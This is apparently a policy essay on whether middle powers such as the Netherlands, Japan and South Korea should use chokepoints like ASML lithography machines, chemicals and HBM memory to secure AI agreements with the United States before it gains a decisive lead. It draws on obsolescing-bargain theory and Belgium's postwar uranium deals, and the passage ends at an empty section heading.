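# Should middle powers secure AI agreements before one state gains a decisive lead? The closing-window argument

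## The argument and what it assumes

The Netherlands has no leading AI company, but it has ASML, whose extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the most advanced AI chips. American AI companies need those chips, so the Dutch government has something to trade and must decide when to trade it. It can ask Washington for guarantees this year, such as permission for Dutch firms and the Dutch armed forces to use the best American models on terms that a later president cannot easily cancel. Or it can let ASML go on selling, watch how the technology develops, and ask later. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Germany face versions of the same choice, with other goods to offer.

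The closing-window argument is the claim that such governments should ask now. Its proponents expect one state, in most accounts the United States, to pull so far ahead in AI that it no longer needs its allies, and they want the allies to settle terms before that happens. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The leader needs something from its allies now.
2. It will need them less later.
3. An agreement that both sides sign now would still constrain the leader later.
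4. Delay costs more than it teaches.

Each of these assumptions can be false even if the other three are true. If the United States could already get what it needs elsewhere, or could force its allies to supply it, the allies would have nothing to bargain with. If cheap machine intelligence makes chip tools and factories more valuable over the years, the allies can take their time. The leader's need might fall as predicted, but the agreement might then lose its value too. A government that signs early may also secure the wrong terms. In 2025 a negotiator might well have focused on the price of access. Then in June 2026, according to the Brookings Institution's *Middle Power AI Agency*, a US export-control order led Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to suspend two of its models for every user, and continuity of supply began to look more important than price. A government that waited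 would also learn whether AI's strategic value is mainly military or mainly economic. If it is mainly military, according to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, great powers can get away with keeping much of the technology locked down.

The more general of the two main objections is that early deals would not bind the leader later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study promises the United States might make to its adversaries. They warn that penalties which look large today could look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Allies start with more trust than adversaries do, but they have weaker threats to fall back on. The objection also reveals a tension in the argument, because a larger fall in the leader's need for its allies strengthens the case for an early deal but gives them less reason to expect the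 deal to last.

The other objection is that the window has already closed. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who has long urged middle powers to bargain, came close to this view after the June order. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, observed that Washington had cut its allies off as a side effect of a domestic dispute, without seriously considering how it would affect them. An administration can neglect a supplier it needs, so this does not show that the United States no longer needs its allies. The two objections call for different responses, because a government that distrusts promises can still bargain for things it can hold, such as chips on its own soil, while one with nothing left to offer needs another plan.

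### Who holds what

Writers define middle powers differently. Leicht counts most advanced economies other than the United States and China. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), names the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, while *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, includes the Gulf states. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes them as large enough to have serious military ambitions for AI but unable to own and control all the hardware, software and data behind it. These definitions share the idea of a state with substantial wealth and capacity that does not lead frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Leading takes a great deal of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run those systems.

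Middle powers sit mostly at the two ends of the AI supply chain, and the leading state sits in the middle. The chain starts with chipmaking machines, where the Netherlands holds the critical step. Fabrication plants, above all in Taiwan, use these machines to make processors, many of them designed by American companies such as Nvidia, and South Korea supplies the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. The chips then go into data centres, where companies train models. ECFR estimates that the United States and China together have around 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models, while all other countries released 13. The chain ends with users, who live everywhere, and with the factories that turn a model's output into medicines or machines, in which Germany and Japan are strong.

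The tightest chokepoints are upstream. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that withholding it stops or slows the rest. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of firms supply the memory and the lithography machines. The Netherlands does not fully control a chokepoint on its own soil, however. Brookings points out that US export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology, so Washington has a say in where those machines go.

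Leverage is what one side can credibly give or withhold to change what the other side does. ASML's machines give the Dutch government leverage only if Washington believes that the Dutch government would stop shipments, forgo the revenue and put up with retaliation. The value of that threat then depends on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. Suppose the United States would lose 80 units of value this year by going without Dutch machines. It would then concede at most 80 to keep them coming. Once American firms can build a tolerable substitute, the United States might lose only 20 by going without, so it would concede at most 20, even if the Dutch machines are as good as before. The Dutch outside option also gets worse as Dutch firms come to rely on American models, because losing them would hurt more each year, so the Dutch government will settle for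 less.

Proponents expect this process to end in a decisive advantage, a lead large enough that its holder can get its way against all other states and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out how believers expect a state to reach it. AI systems take over AI research, so the state with the best systems also improves them fastest, and its lead grows by itself. The state then uses that lead to develop new weapons and defences, perhaps including cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, until it can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the result as a shift from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

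Whether any state can gain a decisive advantage is very uncertain. Patell and Guest point out that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept, and that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold. But the closing-window argument holds despite much of this doubt, because the leader will need its allies less once it can replace what they sell. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Alex Amadori and co-authors, estimates that the superpowers could build domestic supply chains in "a handful of years", and for the Dutch government that estimate probably matters more than any forecast of military dominance. An ally that loses one source of leverage may still find another, but a decisive advantage for the leader would make the loss permanent.

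### Three versions of the case

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the most direct version of the argument. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and thinks the United States could eventually produce as much as 99 percent of world output. He argues that its allies can bargain because of its rivalry with China. It is unclear which of the two would win, so the United States needs the allies' chips and their diplomatic and military support. Davidson thinks the allies should provide these in exchange for frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces.

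He thinks access might be enough by itself, because AI creates value only in combination with factories, physical labour, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these lie outside the United States. If their owners keep much of the gain, middle powers stay rich enough to matter. In case they don't, he wants middle powers to press at the same time for limits on what a superintelligence may help the United States do to other states. He is most explicit about timing when he discusses these limits, arguing that the longer middle powers wait, the further ahead the United States will be and the less they can demand. He acknowledges that Washington might find such limits unacceptable and that they might be very hard to verify.

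Leicht emphasises economic indispensability. He advises a middle power to pick a sector that AI needs in order to have real-world effects, and to build its economic and foreign policy around that sector. He reasons that if a model makes every factory several times as productive, the state that owns the model gains a great deal from allies who bring more factories. Germany or Japan could trade their industrial capacity for model access and protection, and he advises doing so early because he expects the terms to worsen as AI grows. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht adds a second trade, in which countries offer sites, electricity or money for American data centres in return for guaranteed access. If Washington broke the deal, it would lose usable compute that American firms had already paid for.

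If cheap intelligence makes bottlenecks more valuable, an ally that owns one might do better to wait. Leicht's reply, as far as he gives one, is that no bottleneck lasts. In his interview with Tom Reed, recorded in June 2026, the reason given is that the United States would have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut its partners out. The bottleneck's value and the leader's ability to replace it may therefore both rise, and which rises faster is an empirical question whose answer will differ by product. The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole approach. Her *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) calls the integration of European industry with American AI companies a recipe for further capture. If she is right, some early deals would reduce the leverage they were meant to use.

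Amadori and co-authors start from expectations close to Davidson's but arrive at a very different policy. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that no international mechanism prevents dangerous AI development, and that AI automates the main bottlenecks of AI research. Under these assumptions, the superpowers race until one achieves lasting dominance, a state that is about to lose attacks first, or the winner loses control of its AI, which could lead to human extinction. A middle power can neither compete in this race nor stop it alone, so it may ally with one superpower and hope for a good outcome. Amadori and co-authors call this the "Vassal's Wager".

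For the wager to succeed, the patron must win the AI race, keep control of what it builds, avoid a war with its rivals, and then choose to respect the sovereignty of an ally that has no recourse against it. If each of these had a 70 percent chance, a figure used purely for illustration, and they were independent, which they surely aren't, the wager would succeed about one time in four. Davidson's plan is in effect an attempt to secure terms from the patron before making the wager. Amadori and co-authors would rather middle powers avoid the wager and stop superintelligence being built at all, through a treaty among themselves that would put pressure on the superpowers to join. They offer no detailed forecast for the case where AI progress levels off before it automates AI research, but they still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage in that case if companies under superpower jurisdiction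 automate large parts of middle powers' economies.

Policy institutes have put forward milder forms of the argument. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks whether "bridge powers" will act together before their dependencies deepen. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a workshop paper from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, takes the American side. It assumes, without trying to prove, that the United States itself has only a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how AI spreads, and that middle powers are becoming crucial partners and suppliers. If so, both sides have a reason to settle early, which puts allies in a better position than if only they were short of time.

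### What an agreement could secure

The proposals have different aims. One is frontier access, the ability of a foreign government or firm to use frontier AI on dependable terms. ECFR considers it necessary for enjoying the technology's economic and security benefits. It is also the aim with a working precedent. The United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to obtain advanced American models, in what Chatham House, the London think tank, describes as a carefully negotiated alignment. A breach of an access deal is quickly apparent because the service stops, and an ally that still has something to withhold can respond.

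Protection of sovereignty is a promise that the leader will not use AI-derived power to attack or coerce the ally. Access to AI does not provide this protection, because a country could have every American model on its servers and still receive a demand for a military base or a piece of its territory. If the leader broke the promise, it would probably do so when the ally could no longer do anything about it, so this aim depends most on the premise that an early agreement constrains a later, stronger leader.

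Restraint on development would limit the building of the most powerful systems, and so prevent a decisive advantage rather than govern its use. Barnett says this would require a cap on the computing power used in any one training run, AI chips gathered into monitored data centres, and international inspection so that rivals can trust one another. The United States and China would both have to accept these measures. Barnett also describes a different closing window, which concerns every government's ability to restrain AI and has little to do with allied leverage. He cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which makes any cap harder to enforce. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other states may also have no way to verify that every copy has been deleted.

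A government's first priority should depend on what it expects AI to become. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the "dominance" doctrine, the first state to build superintelligence controls it and overpowers the rest, so protecting sovereignty is most urgent. Under the "extinction" doctrine, nobody controls superintelligence, so stopping it matters far more than having access to it. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance between states, so a good access deal may be all an ally needs.

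The three aims compete for the same leverage, so a government unsure which doctrine is right would struggle to pursue them all at once. Access deals like Leicht's pay for more data centres and so help the leader move faster. Davidson lists as a drawback of his own plan that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could bring it sooner. If the Dutch government, for example, promises to keep allowing exports of ASML's machines in return for access, it can no longer threaten to block them to demand restraint.

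## Why bargaining power changes after a deal: the obsolescing bargain

The Dutch government's promise to keep exporting is an example of a general problem, which is that carrying out a deal changes what each side can threaten afterwards. Many governments and foreign companies learned this in the early 1970s, when developing countries nationalised mines and oil fields whose foreign owners they had once courted. Raymond Vernon, an American economist, described the pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). His model, the obsolescing bargain, explains why terms that both sides accept before an investment can lose support once the investor has spent the money. Applied to AI, the model helps show which allies should expect to lose bargaining power after signing and which might gain it.

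### How the bargain loses its support

Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe the process. Suppose a country has copper but lacks the capital and skill to mine it. A foreign company has both and can choose among several countries, so the government offers low taxes and other favourable terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move its money elsewhere, and the risk that justified the generous terms has gone because everyone knows the copper is there. If the mine earns more than anyone expected and the profits leave the country, the terms start to look like a bad deal. Meanwhile, local people learn the business, and local firms emerge that could replace the company. The government then takes more, through measures ranging from higher taxes to expropriation.

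Suppose a mine will earn $30 million a year before tax, and the company needs to keep $15 million of that to justify building it. Before construction, the government can charge at most $15 million a year, because at any higher tax the company would invest elsewhere. Once the mine is built, the company can't recover the construction money. If closing the mine and selling the machinery would bring in the equivalent of only $2 million a year, the company will keep operating under a tax as high as $28 million. And if the mine could earn $25 million a year with local engineers running it, the government has an alternative to the company that it lacked at the start.

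The company has therefore lost power both because its asset is stuck in the host country and because the host no longer needs its skills. In mining these conditions tend to occur together, but an AI agreement may well produce only one of them.

Chile nationalised its American-owned copper mines in 1971. Theodore Moran, who studied the industry at the time, found that Kennecott, one of the two main companies, had built alliances in Chile and abroad that helped it obtain nearly full compensation. Anaconda, the other, had no domestic allies and received no compensation. Two companies are too few to prove much, but Moran's conclusion is plausible that an investor who expects the terms to deteriorate can reduce what it has at risk and make a breach more damaging for the host.

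Eden and colleagues, citing a 1986 study by Barbara Jenkins, describe how oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program by moving their drilling rigs out of the country, cancelling new investments and getting the US government to take their side. A host government has power over what a company has already built, but the company still decides whether to build more.

### Why manufacturers kept their terms longer

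The largest test of the model in these sources covers manufacturing instead of mining. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) collected data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He measured the outcome of bargaining by the American parent's share of each subsidiary, reasoning that a strong government can make a foreign company share ownership with local partners. This measure can't distinguish parents with just enough bargaining power to keep full ownership from those with more, so Kobrin used a Tobit regression, a statistical method designed for outcomes with a ceiling.

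He found that relative bargaining power explained the outcomes, but that investors in manufacturing did not face the built-in loss of power that earlier studies had found in mining and oil. Power could shift to the host where the technology was mature and the factory had few links to the company's operations elsewhere. Where technology kept changing and production was becoming more international, the company's position weakened very slowly and could even improve. This is probably because a government whose engineers have mastered last year's process still needs the company for next year's. A factory that makes one component for a worldwide network is also worth much less to a government that seizes it.

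Kobrin recognised that ownership is a rough measure of success, since a 60 percent share is a poor result for a company that wanted 100 percent but a good one for a company that wanted 66. Mexico and Brazil accounted for a third of his observations, though his main results changed little when he allowed for this. He also compared subsidiaries rather than following the same contracts year by year, which makes his study weaker evidence about change over time. Other studies reached similar conclusions, however. Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, had already found that foreign ownership seemed to depend on the company's level of technology and on how much of a subsidiary's output went to its sister companies. Sushil Vachani's later study of India between 1973 and 1985 separated success in a single negotiation from the trend over several, and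 found that companies with more advanced technology did better at stopping their terms from getting worse.

Even in oil, the companies' loss of bargaining power could reverse. Kobrin notes that once production moved into deep, difficult offshore waters, governments needed the companies' technology again and the companies regained some of their power. Vernon had allowed for this possibility.

In Mexico's car industry, bargaining power even shifted in the opposite direction. Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe found that the Mexican government was strongest when foreign carmakers first entered, because they wanted access to its market. The carmakers gained power once they had built close ties with local suppliers and dealers. They could also keep promising new technology, which gave the government a reason to stay on good terms with them.

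By the time Eden and colleagues wrote, most specialists thought that Vernon's model was no longer useful. Few governments still screened foreign investors on arrival, and many competed to attract them. Eden and colleagues proposed keeping the model's core idea, that results depend on each side's goals, resources and constraints, but dropping the idea of a single entry deal that then decays. In their "political bargaining model", companies and governments bargain repeatedly over the policies that affect a whole industry, and local firms, pressure groups and other governments take part. Earlier agreements limit what either side can offer in later rounds. In Canada, for example, the big three American carmakers had become insiders with privileged access to markets and inputs, and the arrival of Asian carmakers then upset the settlement and started new rounds of bargaining. Vernon's pattern is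 a rare special case of this model.

The revised model is more realistic but predicts less, because it includes so many parties and constraints that it can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. It is mainly useful to a government negotiating over AI as a reason to look past the first agreement and consider what it will still be able to withhold in the next round.

### Which side of the bargain an ally is on

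In Vernon's model, bargaining power shifts from the foreign company to the host country after a deal. An ally of the United States could be in the position of either the company or the host country, depending on what it contributes.

An ally that supplies inputs resembles the company. Once a South Korean memory chip is running in an American data centre, South Korea can threaten only to withhold future shipments, so its leverage depends on how many more chips the United States will need. The Netherlands loses its leverage if American firms learn to build a substitute for ASML's machines. In both cases, the ally's power can fall after a deal even if everyone behaves honestly, because the leader has stockpiled the input or learned to replace it. This supports the closing-window argument for suppliers.

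Kobrin's results suggest that a supplier's bargaining power could fall slowly if it keeps improving its product. An American copy of today's lithography machine would be of limited help to a chipmaker that needed the next model. But the hosts in Kobrin's study were developing countries trying to learn from some of the world's most advanced companies. Here the learner would be the United States, which has far more engineers and capital, and perhaps AI systems that speed up the work. His findings may therefore make the suppliers' position look safer than it is, and how long it would take to replace particular chips and tools matters more than the general pattern.

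An ally that hosts data centres resembles Vernon's host country. Before construction, an American company can compare sites in a dozen countries and make them compete for the investment. Afterwards, it has a building, a grid connection and a lot of equipment in one of them. The host could then raise electricity charges, tax the site or demand a share of its computing capacity, and the company would tolerate a lot before abandoning the site. For this ally the closing-window argument partly reverses, since its bargaining power should rise after the deal. It still has reason to get the data centres built soon, because the companies may build elsewhere if it waits too long. But it has less reason to insist on every concession at the start, when its position is weakest.

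The cases above suggest some limits to the host's advantage. AI chips go out of date, so a host that seized a data centre would soon need new chips from the companies whose property it had taken. Here the changing technology that Kobrin described would favour the investor. American companies could also spread their data centres over many countries, so that no one host held much of their capacity, or follow Kennecott's example and build alliances with local firms that would suffer from a seizure. They might also insist on an investment treaty before they build.

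The US government backs the companies, as it did in Canada. If AI makes the United States much stronger, it will be able to threaten worse retaliation just as the host gains more company assets to use as leverage. A host's bargaining power might therefore rise for some years after construction and then fall, and it could disappear if the United States gained a decisive advantage.

A third group of allies mainly offers customers, and the Mexican car case is the better guide for them. American AI companies that sell to a country's hospitals, ministries and banks invest little there that its government could seize, while the country's alternatives to a deal get worse as it comes to rely on their models. Such an ally should ask for terms before adoption spreads, even though it is formally the host.

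Many governments will fall into more than one of these groups. If South Korea sold memory chips and hosted American data centres, its leverage as a supplier might decline while its leverage as a host grew. It would do best to seek firm commitments now in return for the chips and keep its freedom to renegotiate over the data centres. A single twenty-year agreement covering both would secure what it could get for the chips now, but would stop it from using its growing leverage as a host.

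### Belgium's uranium

Belgium faced a choice of this kind in 1944. It controlled the Shinkolobwe mine through its colony, the Congo, and the United States and Britain wanted the mine's exceptionally rich uranium ore for their atomic programmes. Three weeks after Allied troops freed Brussels, Belgium's foreign minister sent the American ambassador a memorandum of agreement with the two countries (Spaak, 1944, *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*). Belgium agreed to ensure the delivery of ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide. It also gave the two governments first refusal on all uranium and thorium ore from the Congo until ten years after the delivery contract was complete. In return, they agreed to buy the ore and to help the mining company, Union Minière, obtain the materials it needed to reopen the mine.

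In return for first refusal on the ore, the United States and Britain promised that if they decided to use it as a commercial source of energy, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms". The agreement set no date and did not define "equitable", and the promise depended on a decision that only the two buyers could make. Belgium also agreed not to use its own ore for energy without their consent. The agreement was a military secret, which made it hard for Belgian politicians to put public pressure on the buyers.

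Belgium spent the next seven years trying to find out what the promise meant. In May 1947 the American ambassador passed on a memorandum from Spaak, who called the energy clause "of paramount importance for Belgium" and asked how the two governments intended to carry it out (Kirk, 1947, *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*). In September 1949, days after President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test, Spaak's successor Paul van Zeeland raised the clause again in Washington. Arneson's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him wondering whether Belgium might have a research reactor or, failing that, whether Belgian scientists might join part of the American reactor programme.

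The two buyers replied in April 1951 in the US State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*. They wrote that they could not carry out the clause for "an appreciable time to come" because nobody had yet put atomic energy to commercial use. Instead, they offered technical help and $8 million over four years towards a Belgian atomic programme. They estimated they would pay at least $68 million for Congolese uranium over the same period, so the $8 million would add about 12 percent to the price.

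Belgium still had bargaining power in 1951, although the story so far fits the pessimistic reading, in which an ally hands over something valuable for a vague promise. The basic price had risen from $1.45 a pound in 1945 to $3.40, and the buyers had already agreed to $3.90 from the middle of the year. Belgium had also introduced a tax of 60 francs a kilogram on the ore in 1947 and raised it to 85 francs in 1948. It asked for more in its reply of June 1951, which appears in the US State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*. The buyers had argued that the only fair price was one based on the cost of production, because uranium had no world market. (Their own right of first refusal over the Congo's ore was one reason it had none.) The Belgians answered that the deposits were small and irreplaceable and might run out by the end of the contracts. They added that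 the buyers were paying $2 to $2.50 a pound more for ore from Colorado, so even an extra tax of 200 francs a kilogram (about $1.80 a pound, compared with the 40 cents on offer) would leave the Congo's ore cheaper.

The two sides met in Washington ten days later. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951) record that Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said he would rather not agree to a tax at all. He thought Congress would provide the money more readily if Belgium simply imposed the tax and left the United States no choice but to pay. A buyer with other suppliers would probably not have invited such a tax. In July, the commission approved a draft memorandum that gave the Congo more revenue and Belgium technical help, according to its *Meeting No. 578* (1951).

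Belgium could reopen the terms because the ore was still scarce. The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre* gives the American purchases for 1953 as 1,600 tons from the Congo, 500 from South Africa and 100 from Portugal, while the full programme would need 9,150 tons a year. Belgium was also partly in the position of Vernon's host, because the two buyers had invested, or were about to invest, $13 million in developing Shinkolobwe and couldn't withdraw it. But each shipment left less ore in the ground, which limited Belgium's power. Pierre Ryckmans, who spoke for Belgium at the June meeting, called uranium an asset that would be exhausted. The Congolese had no part in the negotiations, but he said the colonial government would have to account to them for what it had obtained in exchange.

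Belgium got something closer to the original promise in 1955, eleven years after the agreement. Under the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement for Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), Belgium was to receive information on power reactors, places for its staff at the construction of Britain's Calder Hall reactors, and uranium enriched to at most 20 percent. The buyers' first option on the Congo's ore fell to 90 percent of output for 1956 and 1957, and to 75 percent for the next three years. Belgium also gained the right to buy uranium back from Britain, but only if production in Belgium and the Congo fell by as much as 80 percent from its 1955 rate, and if the United States and Britain had either turned their military stockpiles over to civilian use or fully met their own civilian needs.

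These were real benefits, but Belgium's early start had given it little lead over other countries. The United States signed its civil nuclear agreement with Belgium on 15 June 1955, and the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1956) lists similar agreements from that June, July and August with countries including Canada, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Denmark and Greece. Most of these countries had supplied nothing comparable to the uranium from Shinkolobwe. Belgium did get some preference. The United States allowed it up to 8 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for test reactors, compared with 6 for Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands, apparently to show that Belgium came first.

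By 1958 new mines had ended the shortage, and the American and British buyers told Belgium that they were unlikely to want any Congolese uranium after 1960. Belgium had lost its leverage within fifteen years, as the closing-window argument would predict. Its best time to bargain, however, probably came after August 1945, when everyone knew what uranium could do and, for most of the next decade, the buyers could not get enough of it. Earlier, in September 1944, it had been a newly liberated country dealing with the powers that had freed it, over a metal whose importance was still secret. Belgium did use the postwar shortage to raise its price and its taxes, but it had already given away the right to look for another buyer.

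## How fast hardware leverage erodes

Belgium lost its leverage over the uranium buyers once other countries had opened enough mines. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan will lose their leverage over the United States once it can get comparable machines, materials and chips elsewhere, at a different date for each product. A government can assess its own leverage by asking what would stop if it withheld its product, how soon it would stop, how long the leading state would take to replace the product, and what that state could withhold in return.

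A product that nobody could replace for ten years may still give a middle power little leverage if cutting off supply would take two years to hurt the leader. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute before moving to Harvard, sets a demanding standard for leverage. The leader must have no easy substitute and lose more from a cut-off than the middle power does, and the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough to matter.

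### What keeps running after a cut-off

A cut-off stops new deliveries but does not remove what the leader already has. Memory chips already in American data centres would keep working, and so would lithography machines already in chip factories, as long as someone serviced the machines.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and would normally triple that stock every year, which is close to recent estimates for the world's AI chips. For simplicity, suppose a tenth of the chips fail or go out of service each year. If no new chips arrive, the leader has 90 units after one year and 81 after two, instead of the 300 and 900 it had expected.

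Cutting off new lithography machines would work more slowly, because chip factories could keep producing with the machines they have. If the leader's stock had been tripling each year, it would be growing by about 110 units a year at the cut-off. If chip output then stayed level, the leader would have about 200 units after one year and 300 after two.

| Leader's compute (100 at the start) | After one year | After two years |
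|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 300 | 900 |
| No new lithography machines | about 200 | about 300 |
| No new chips | 90 | 81 |

The middle row probably overstates the damage, because machines that arrived shortly before the cut-off would still be coming into use and designers would still be getting more computing out of each wafer. The damage also depends on how fast compute would otherwise have grown. If it only doubled each year, a complete stop to new chips would leave the leader with 45 percent of the compute it had planned after one year and 20 percent after two.

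In every case the leader keeps most of its initial compute but loses the growth it expected. That loss is serious in a race with China if China keeps adding chips, but much smaller if the leader already has enough compute to reach a decisive advantage. Developers would meanwhile keep improving their algorithms, which Barnett considers a large source of progress in its own right.

Servicing gives a machine supplier some hold over machines it has already sold. ASML stations engineers at its customers' factories, and Dylan notes that these engineers can learn some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, only by experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter* (2026), €3.29 billion of ASML's €11.66 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from machines it had already installed, much of it for upgrades. If ASML withdrew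 its engineers and spare parts too, chip output would start to fall, although it is hard to say how quickly.

### Lithography machines

ASML makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which chipmakers use for processes of 5 nanometres and below. (Nanometre figures name generations of chip technology, and smaller means newer.) Its only competitor in the older deep ultraviolet immersion machines is Nikon of Japan. Trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) reports estimates that ASML has 94 percent of the whole lithography market.

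The Dutch government could do little harm to American AI companies by stopping ASML's shipments to the United States. Only 13 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026 went there, while 32 percent went to Taiwan and 31 percent to South Korea. To hurt American AI companies, the Dutch would have to cut off the Taiwanese and Korean factories that make their chips, which would first hurt two other middle powers. Even then the effect would be slow. Judging by TSMC's schedule in Arizona, a new factory takes most of a year to reach volume production after its machines arrive. Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics* adds that a single chip then takes four to six months to make.

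Replacement would be slower still. After Congress cut federal funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel created a consortium to continue it, and ASML later joined and received a licence to make the machines. Chipmakers did not use them in mass production until around 2019, after companies had spent tens of billions of dollars on development. The light source alone has more than 450,000 components. A laser produces the light by heating droplets of tin to 220,000 degrees Celsius, tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb that light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors with hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick.

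Only Zeiss, a German optics company, makes those mirrors, so the Dutch chokepoint depends on a German one. If Germany withheld them, ASML would have to stop making new EUV machines once it had used up its stock. But ASML would suffer first, so Germany could hardly use the mirrors against the United States without Dutch agreement.

An American competitor to ASML could draw on expertise already in the United States. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, and ASML has a large research base in Connecticut. The United States lacks Zeiss's mirrors, the lasers that the German company Trumpf makes for the light source, and ASML's experience integrating the parts. No other way of printing circuits is ready to replace ASML's. Canon has worked for years on stamping patterns onto wafers but has not yet found a stamp whose tiny features survive repeated use. If Canon succeeded, the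 chokepoint would move to Japan, and the United States would still depend on an ally.

Ten years seems a reasonable rough guess for how long an American developer would need to replace ASML's machines without ASML's help. The originals took about twenty years, but a second developer would know that the method works. Very capable AI could shorten that time.

### Japan's materials and tools

Japan's strongest position is in materials. Factories use these up, so cutting off materials would hurt sooner than cutting off machines. Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO are major suppliers of silicon wafers. Shin-Etsu, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are also important makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints its pattern. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD findings that chipmaking can involve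 more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A factory that runs out of even one of them may have to stop. After a cut-off, this would probably happen within weeks or months, depending on the factory's stocks, and a factory in Arizona would be as vulnerable as one in Taiwan.

Japan used this leverage in 2019, when it restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). The United States could do the same with more money, and a chemical plant is a far smaller project than an EUV programme. But it would have to replace many separate products and test each substitute before relying on it in production. It would probably replace the most obvious materials within a few years and remain dependent on some of the obscure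 ones for longer.

Japan probably gets less leverage from its chipmaking tools than from its materials. The United States has strong toolmakers of its own, such as Lam Research, and Nikon competes with ASML only in older lithography machines. But ORF America's *Building Resilient Supply Chains* notes that many of the United States' suppliers of specialised machines are in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and expects American buyers to have trouble diversifying in some areas.

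### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed close to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. The newest generation, HBM4, goes into Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. If South Korea withheld HBM, American companies could keep making processors for a while but would have too little memory to turn them into working accelerators.

Three companies supply nearly all HBM. The American company Micron has a share in the mid-teens, according to Kim (2026) in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*, which leaves about 85 percent for South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung. HBM is a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and South Korea's lead is smaller in the wider DRAM market. Samsung has 38 percent of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 29, Micron 21 and the Chinese company CXMT 9, according to the Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in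 global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

Micron already knows how to make HBM4 and was increasing production twice as fast as it had with the previous generation, but it lacks factory capacity. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, was aiming for an HBM market share of more than 20 percent by the end of the year. To replace both Korean suppliers, Micron would have to multiply its output six or seven times. Mehrotra expected a new plant in Taiwan to start shipping in mid-2027 and a packaging site in Singapore to add HBM capacity in the first half of that year. Both would belong to an American company, but neither is in the United States, and Taiwan could stop exports from the plant there.

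Micron is not gaining steadily either. In the second quarter of 2026, its DRAM market share came within one percentage point of SK Hynix's, the closest it had been in twelve years, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). One quarter later, it was eight points behind, according to the same market tracker.

SK Hynix lost some of its market share that spring because it had signed long-term supply agreements earlier than its rivals. An analyst quoted in Herald Business explained that such agreements set upper and lower limits on the price, so a supplier that signs early in a boom ends up selling below the market price. South Korea could make the same mistake if it traded memory for access while memory was still getting scarcer.

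American buyers may also find memory outside the alliance. Apple has reportedly lobbied the Trump administration for permission to use CXMT's chips. Those chips would relieve the shortage of ordinary memory but do little to ease the HBM shortage for now.

### Leading-edge fabrication

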